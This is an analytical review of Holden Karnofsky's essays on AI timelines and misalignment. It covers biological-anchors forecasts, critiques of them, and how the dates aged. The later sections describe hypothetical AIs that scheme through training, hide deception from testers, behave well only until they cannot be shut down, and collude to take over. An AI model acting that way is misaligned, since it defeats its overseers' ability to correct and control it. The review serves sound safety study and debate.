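The two quantities meet just before 2040. The long horizon takes about 10³⁸ operations, over 3,000 times as many, but delays the date by only about eight years if every trend continues. Speeding up a single trend can shift the date just as much. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year from 2020, that would bring the date forward to 2031, but only if Cotra's cap of about a thousandfold on algorithmic gains for this anchor were also lifted.

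Her full forecast combined all six anchors and had a median of about 2050. Karnofsky thought this was more likely to be too late than too early, because someone might well find a cheaper method than brute force. He still stayed close to her dates, saying he preferred to err on the conservative side.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, rejected the whole approach. His December 2021 essay calls biology-inspired timelines "the trick that never works". He argues that brains and computers work so differently that you can infer very little about the computation one needs from the computation the other uses. He also expected new ideas to make the calculation irrelevant, because if current methods needed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. Alexander compares this to the airplane,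 which nobody could build in 1900 but people could build by 1920.

Karnofsky had already conceded some of this two weeks earlier. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, one of the supplements he didn't record, he says that transformative AI almost certainly won't come from one giant run of blind trial and error. He also expects obstacles other than computation, such as finding suitable training data. He still finds the method useful for judging which forecasts would be surprising. By 2060, on Cotra's projections, developers would be "swimming in compute", and by 2100 they could afford to repeat all the computation of evolution. He could sympathize with anyone who put the chance of transformative AI within these ranges:

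| Date | Karnofsky's estimate | Range he could sympathize with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | two-thirds | one-third to 90% |

Later that December, Karnofsky (2021) answered Yudkowsky in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He says most of the critique is aimed at assumptions Cotra explicitly doesn't make about how transformative AI will be developed.

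The bounding defense works much better for late dates than for early ones. If brute force would be enough by 2060, a cleverer method could only bring the date forward, so it makes sense to be surprised if transformative AI hasn't arrived by then. But the same reasoning doesn't set an earliest date, so Karnofsky needs other reasons for his reluctance to go above 50% for 2036. He says that fifteen years might not be long enough to assemble the right training data, and that he saw no particular reason to expect a breakthrough in that time. These are reasonable guesses, but Cotra's calculation doesn't support them.

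His forecast is also later than his own impression of the evidence suggests. He says he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI didn't arrive by 2060, which on most topics would mean a probability of 60–65%, but he lowered it to 50% because of the burden of proof. The lower figure is conservative only for someone who worries more about falling for hype than about being unprepared.

### What went wrong with the dates

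Cotra brought her own median forward to 2040 in August 2022. Hadshar replaced the inputs to Cotra's model with predictions from a forecasting tournament held that year, made by about 30 superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction. This moved the median to about 2090, mainly because the superforecasters expected spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years. They had also predicted that the most expensive run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, which was already wrong by mid-2023.

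Cotra's forecast of AI progress also turned out to be too slow. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson published a version of her model in which AI speeds up its own development, and the median moved from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs with what had happened. As Alexander recounts, Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computation, which adjusts for better algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. With the corrected inputs, Davidson's model gives about 2030.

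They had been nearly right about spending and hardware prices. Most of the error was in algorithms, whose efficiency was tripling each year instead of growing by about 30%. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to reach a fixed score halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers couldn't optimize for it directly. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones that people have already worked on extensively.

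Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* had made the related criticism that most of her effort went into the computation required and relatively little into the trends that make it affordable. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety group, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for those trends instead of ranges.

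Neither side of the dispute was entirely right. Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's dates were too late, but the new paradigm he expected hasn't appeared, and Alexander credits scaling up existing methods with most of the progress. Karnofsky was right that the model could be informative without being accurate, but a method whose forecast moves by twenty years when one neglected input changes can't rule out many early dates.

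### Forecasting without experts

Karnofsky says there were no experts on forecasting transformative AI who could settle such disputes. The subject draws on computer science, neuroscience, economics and the philosophy of probability, and no academic field covered all of it. He didn't want to rely on AI researchers alone, because they know only part of the picture, and building a technology is a different skill from predicting its future. He compares relying only on them to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change.

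In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky imagines a skeptic who finds the discussion small and insular and would rather wait until hundreds or thousands of experts have reached a consensus. He agrees that the discussion is insular but objects to waiting, because a field could take decades to form and the technology might arrive first. He also thinks publicity is the best way to attract whoever can refute him. Open Philanthropy had already commissioned outside reviews of several of its reports, and that process made him more confident.

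This is a good argument for taking the forecast seriously, but it gives no reason to think the numbers are right. The reviews help somewhat, although the organization that wrote the reports also chose the reviewers.

In June 2022, Karnofsky addressed the more general worry that nobody can predict technology decades ahead in "The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine". He had asked Arb Research, a consultancy, to score old predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He picked them because they were famous for their stories, not for having been right. Most of the predictions looked at least 30 years ahead. Asimov got about half of his right, including some that were far from obvious. Clarke did about as well, though his correct predictions were less impressive, and Heinlein got roughly 35% right.

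Dan Luu, a programmer who writes about technology, was much less impressed. In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022), he graded a different group of futurists and found that most had very poor records. The better ones tended to know their subject in depth. He also thought the scoring Karnofsky relied on was too generous. Such records are hard to judge partly because there is no natural standard for a good hit rate, since getting half right is excellent for bold predictions but terrible for safe ones. Karnofsky admits this, and "fine" is his own judgment.

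### How the forecast has aged

By 2025, opinion had shifted toward much earlier dates. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* contrasts two forecasts. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, while Epoch AI's co-founder Ege Erdil gave a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Erdil was the example of long timelines, but even he expected something close to PASTA earlier than Karnofsky had in 2021.

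By early 2026, according to Alexander, most forecasts fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Later dates came mainly from people who thought current methods would not lead to transformative AI, the opposite of what Cotra had assumed. Karnofsky's forecast of even odds by 2060 was now later than most.

If the earliest of these dates prove right, Karnofsky's forecast will look too late, but that won't refute it, since things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. A forecaster who said 50% in 2021 would have done better, having given the outcome five times the probability Karnofsky did if his figure is taken as exactly 10%. He said "more than 10%", which can't be scored precisely. His unwillingness to sympathize with anything above 50% for 2036 is easier to criticize, since it dismissed people who now look more farsighted than he was.

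An early arrival would not weaken the series' argument, since premise 3 requires only that transformative AI arrive before 2100. It would matter more to anyone who had used the forecast to plan. In 2021 Karnofsky told readers that transformative AI by 2036 was plausible but not "a good default expectation", and someone relying on that could easily have assumed there were decades left to prepare.

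## The readings on misaligned AI and what to do about it

AI that could do all the work of science would be enormously useful to whoever controlled it. Karnofsky's other AI readings are about the chance that nobody would control it, and what people could do about that now. The September 2021 guest post, "Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning", explains how developers could lose control of such AI.

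### Saints, sycophants and schemers

In the guest post, Cotra imagines an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child has no résumés, references or trusted advisers, and must judge candidates by how they behave in an interview or a work trial. Some candidates are saints, who want to look after the child's interests, some are sycophants, who want to please the child now, whatever happens later, and some are schemers, who want the money and power for themselves. All of them could pass any test an eight-year-old is likely to think of.

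The child stands for people training an AI model, and hiring stands for training. In deep learning, developers start with a network of random connections and adjust them over millions or billions of rounds so that the model scores better. They can see the score but know little about how the model gets it. A saint is a model that scores well because it has the goals its developers intended. A sycophant single-mindedly pursues human approval. A schemer has some other goal and performs well in training so that it can pursue that goal later.

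Cotra gives examples of the last two. A sycophant that earns approval when its clients make money might put their money into Ponzi schemes because the returns look very good. If the developers find out and penalize it, the model might become honest or might get better at hiding what it does, and they could have trouble telling which.

Her schemer begins as a model for designing drugs. Early in training, understanding more chemistry and physics nearly always helps, so the model becomes motivated to understand them rather than to please people. Later it learns enough about the world to work out that it is in training, and that its developers would train this curiosity away if they noticed it. It therefore acts like a saint until its release, although it really wants to run huge particle colliders.

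The beginning of this story is the most believable part, because something similar already happens. If an object is red in every training picture, a neural network will usually learn to recognize its color rather than its shape. Both rules fit the pictures, so a perfect score doesn't show which one the network learned. But a network that learns the wrong rule is still far from a model that has long-term goals and hides them. Cotra acknowledges that optimists expect advanced models to be more like tools, and that most arguments on both sides rely on intuitions that are hard to put into words. She leaned toward the pessimists but called her view "fairly unstable".

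In the comments on the Forum copy, one reader objected that even a saint could be slightly wrong about what people want, with terrible results. Another noted that developers train their models rather than hire them fully formed, so they could watch for signs of scheming while a model is still weak. That is a flaw in the analogy, though watching helps only if the signs appear before the model can hide them.

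### Whether AIs could win

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (June 2022), Karnofsky asks whether AIs would succeed if they attacked humanity, leaving aside why they might. He argues that AIs of roughly human ability would be enough, because there could be so many of them. Earlier writers, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had imagined an AI far more intelligent than any person.

His argument relies on training using much more computing power than running the finished model. Using the biological anchors report, he estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI, around 2036, could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The medium-horizon example in the previous section gives a lower number, about 100 million copies. In that example, developers can afford the training run once it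 takes about 3 × 10³¹ operations, and running one brain-sized model for a year takes about 3 × 10²³. Either number could grow, since the copies could earn money to rent more computers.

Karnofsky argues that people might not be able to stop AIs by switching off the servers. The AIs could behave well until they had a real chance of winning, as people planning a revolution usually do, and could recruit human allies to rent property and servers for them. He also doubts that competition among companies would protect anyone if their AIs cooperated with one another.

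Karnofsky acknowledges that he is assuming the AIs would cooperate. He later defends the assumption by suggesting that similar training methods might give many AIs similar aims, and that AIs might find it easier to make enforceable deals with each other than with people. Those guesses are reasonable, but the reading establishes only that a large, united population of AIs would be very dangerous, and leaves open whether one would form.

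### How training could produce dangerous aims

In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* (November 2022), the longest reading on the podcast at 46 minutes, Karnofsky argues that disaster is more likely than not if developers build extremely powerful AI with current methods and take no specific precautions. He uses "aim" to mean choosing actions that lead to a particular outcome. The chess computer Deep Blue aimed for checkmate in this sense, and it didn't need feelings to do so.

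The first danger is that people will reward deception by mistake. Karnofsky supposes that his post on gender relations before agriculture is wrong, and that an AI in training tells him so, with good evidence. Feeling defensive, he marks the answer as bad. The AI might learn to answer honestly, or it might learn to say whatever the judge will believe. Both rules earn the same ratings when the judge is right, but the second earns better ratings when the judge is wrong. Having a panel audit one answer in a hundred doesn't solve the problem, because the AI can learn to please the panel.

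This is the most persuasive part of the reading, since it depends only on fallible judges and a capable learner. The size of the effect is less clear, because honesty might be so much easier to learn that the occasional mistake wouldn't matter. Karnofsky answers that honesty isn't a simple rule either when questions are open-ended and involve values.

He then argues that AIs will probably end up with aims nobody intended. He compares this to evolution, which favored people who had more surviving children but produced people who want status and pleasure and invented birth control. Finally, he argues that an AI could achieve almost any ambitious aim more easily if it controlled the world and couldn't be switched off.

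Karnofsky finds this part "reasonably convincing, but less so than the rest". An AI that wanted only to double its computing power could do that and stop. In a footnote, he offers only a stylized story in response: developers would replace such an AI once it stopped being useful, and over many rounds would end up selecting AIs whose aims are harder to satisfy.

Critics have disputed several of these steps. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope rejects the comparison with evolution. He argues that evolution couldn't penalize a taste for ice cream because our ancestors had no ice cream, whereas developers can penalize a model for unwanted behavior. He adds that models learn about human values directly during training. Karnofsky concedes in another footnote that developers have many tools that natural selection lacked. But Pope's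 argument is weaker when developers can't see the bad behavior, which is the case that worries Karnofsky most.

Katja Grace questions other parts of the case in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). An AI might have only short-term goals, which would give it little reason to take over the world. She also thinks the argument would predict a takeover by corporations, which are more capable than any individual and have goals of their own but haven't taken control of everything.

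In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call misalignment a "speculative" risk. They treat deception as an engineering problem to be dealt with during development and after release. Karnofsky could accept most of that description, but he worries that the engineers might not be able to tell whether they had solved the problem.

### Why good behavior in tests may mislead

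In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (December 2022), Karnofsky wishes AI safety were like car safety, where a test crash is a fairly good guide to a real one. He gives four reasons it may not be, each with an analogy.

If developers train a model to be less deceptive and then catch it deceiving less often, they may have made it honest or just better at avoiding detection. Similarly, the cyclist Lance Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times while many of his rivals were disqualified for doping, and investigators established only later that he had doped too.

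An AI might behave well only while people can still modify it or shut it down, much as King Lear's daughters flattered him while he had power and despised him once he had given them his kingdom. Regulators discovered that Volkswagen's engines behaved differently in laboratory tests, and Karnofsky guesses that testing the cars on real roads helped. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test on an AI, because it would mean giving the AI a real opportunity to take over.

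Karnofsky suggests that researchers could simulate such an opportunity and penalize a model for seizing it. That would help only if the model couldn't tell the simulation from a real opportunity.

Karnofsky's third analogy is medical research that can use only lab mice. In 2022, AI models weren't capable enough to show the behavior he wanted researchers to study. He wasn't sure a model could learn to deceive its supervisors even if developers trained it to. He expected this problem to be temporary, but worried that events could be moving very quickly by the time suitable models existed. He therefore favored training models to show early versions of deception while there was little risk of their defeating anyone.

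The fourth analogy is first contact with extraterrestrials. If AIs became far more capable than people, methods that had worked on human-like AIs might fail without anyone noticing. We can't learn much about that by testing current models. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* assesses current models' alignment positively but raises serious concerns about future models, partly because training away easily detected problems may be the easy part.

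### Reasons for hope

In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a week after the four analogies, Karnofsky describes three approaches to alignment that might work.

The first is "digital neuroscience", which means examining a model's internal workings instead of relying on its behavior. For the child, this would be like reading the candidates' minds. If transformative AI was less than a decade away, he gave researchers about a 50% chance of being able to detect basic signs of deception or unintended aims by the time it arrived. He was less hopeful that they would learn to rewrite those aims.

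Another approach is to limit AIs' abilities or goals. Developers could train a model to write the code a particular person would write, instead of whatever code best achieves a goal. They could also build models whose goals extend only a few hours ahead. Karnofsky expects AIs without such limits to be more powerful eventually, but limited AIs might first do much of the research needed to make the more powerful ones safe. Limited AIs could also speed up work on more powerful ones, so the plan depends on developers putting safety research first.

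The third approach is to have AIs check one another. A model whose only reward comes from finding security flaws has less reason to keep quiet about them. The approach could fail if the AIs colluded. It could also fail if their arguments became too hard for people to judge, just as an eight-year-old might not be able to tell which of two adults was lying when each accused the other.

Karnofsky had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. This is compatible with his claim that disaster is likely by default, because that claim assumes nobody takes precautions. But such a wide range also shows that the readings establish little about the size of the risk when people do take precautions.

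### The deployment problem

Even developers who know how to make AI safe have to decide how quickly to proceed. Karnofsky calls this the deployment problem, and in "Racing Through a Minefield" (December 2022) he compares it to a race in which one mine could kill everybody. A company that rushes could cause a catastrophe, but if it waits, someone less careful might build dangerous AI first. Even if the company's own AI is safe, other developers' AI might not be.

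Karnofsky hopes that cautious developers can always contain incautious ones. They could do more safety research, look for dangers and show others what they find, make deals to avoid a race, and guard their models against theft while sharing safety techniques. Governments could monitor dangerous projects and stop them, by force if necessary. Cautious developers could also release safe AIs to help defend against dangerous ones, for example by fixing security flaws before other AIs exploit them. He thinks all this would be nerve-wracking even if safety took only 10% more effort, because some developers might skip it.

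The problem with the plan is that nearly every company can think of itself as cautious. If cautious developers have to stay near the front, any developer that considers itself cautious has a reason to go faster, and so do its rivals. Karnofsky says in a footnote that it would be easy to be biased in favor of one's own systems, but this point deserves more discussion.

"Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)", a reading from January 2023, surveys issues besides misalignment that could determine how the transition to transformative AI goes. In "How we could stumble into AI catastrophe", from the same month, Karnofsky tells hypothetical stories in which developers respond to early problems by training away the visible misbehavior. Many people relax, but hidden dangers remain and the race continues.

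### From vigilance to specific advice

Karnofsky had much less advice to offer in 2021. In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, he contrasted two ways of seeing the problem. The "competition" frame emphasizes which country or company gets powerful AI first, while the "caution" frame emphasizes avoiding a rush that could be disastrous for everyone. People who favor one frame often want to do things that look harmful to people who favor the other. Karnofsky took both seriously but feared that competition would get too much weight, since helping the good guys win is more exciting than slowing down.

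He thought a few things were worth doing either way, such as research on alignment and on the open strategic questions, making governments more humane, and building a community of people who took the problem seriously. He didn't see money as the main constraint, and wrote that even a trillion dollars sent to the right place wouldn't let everyone stop worrying. So *Call to Vigilance* ends the series by asking people not to rush into action, but to learn about AI and relevant policy, meet others with the same concerns, and perhaps move their careers closer to the subject, so that they will be ready when there is something useful to do.

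By January 2023, Karnofsky was calling his earlier advice "pretty lame". In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, he tries to do better, and first warns that messages about AI can backfire. Someone who hears that AI could be both enormously powerful and dangerous to rush may accept only the first half, which is easier to understand, and help build AI as fast as possible. He says he has seen this happen in several significant cases.

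He would rather people explained how AI could turn against its builders, why evidence of safety might be misleading, and why companies should have to show that powerful systems are safe before releasing them. His own podcast had the same problem as the person in the story. In the 2021 readings he spent hours on how powerful AI could become but, apart from Cotra's guest post, said fairly little about how it could go wrong.

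In *Jobs that can help with the most important century* (February 2023), Karnofsky says the biggest opportunities come from full-time work. His list starts with safety research and engineering, which require technical ability but not necessarily a background in AI, followed by information security to keep powerful models from leaking. A year later, in *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century*, he reported that concrete openings had become easier to find. After joining Anthropic, he told the careers organization 80,000 Hours, in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, that there were plenty of well-defined projects that needed people.

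In the last reading, Karnofsky asks AI companies to prioritize alignment research, strong security, and safety standards, and to avoid hype that could speed up the AI race. He also wants them to prepare employees and investors for decisions that sacrifice profit to prevent a catastrophe. He accepts that they have to balance these measures against commercial success.

Anthropic's managers could agree with nearly all of that, and Karnofsky had a personal interest in the company through his wife, Daniela Amodei. He disclosed her position in footnotes to several of the written posts, including "High-level hopes", but listeners would have missed this if he skipped the footnotes. According to Podchaser's transcript of a 2023 interview, he took leave from Open Philanthropy in March that year to explore working directly on AI safety. He joined Anthropic less than two years later. None of this makes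 his arguments wrong, and much of his advice would cost an AI company money. But his claim that the world needs cautious companies to stay competitive also justifies Anthropic's existence, so it deserves extra scrutiny.
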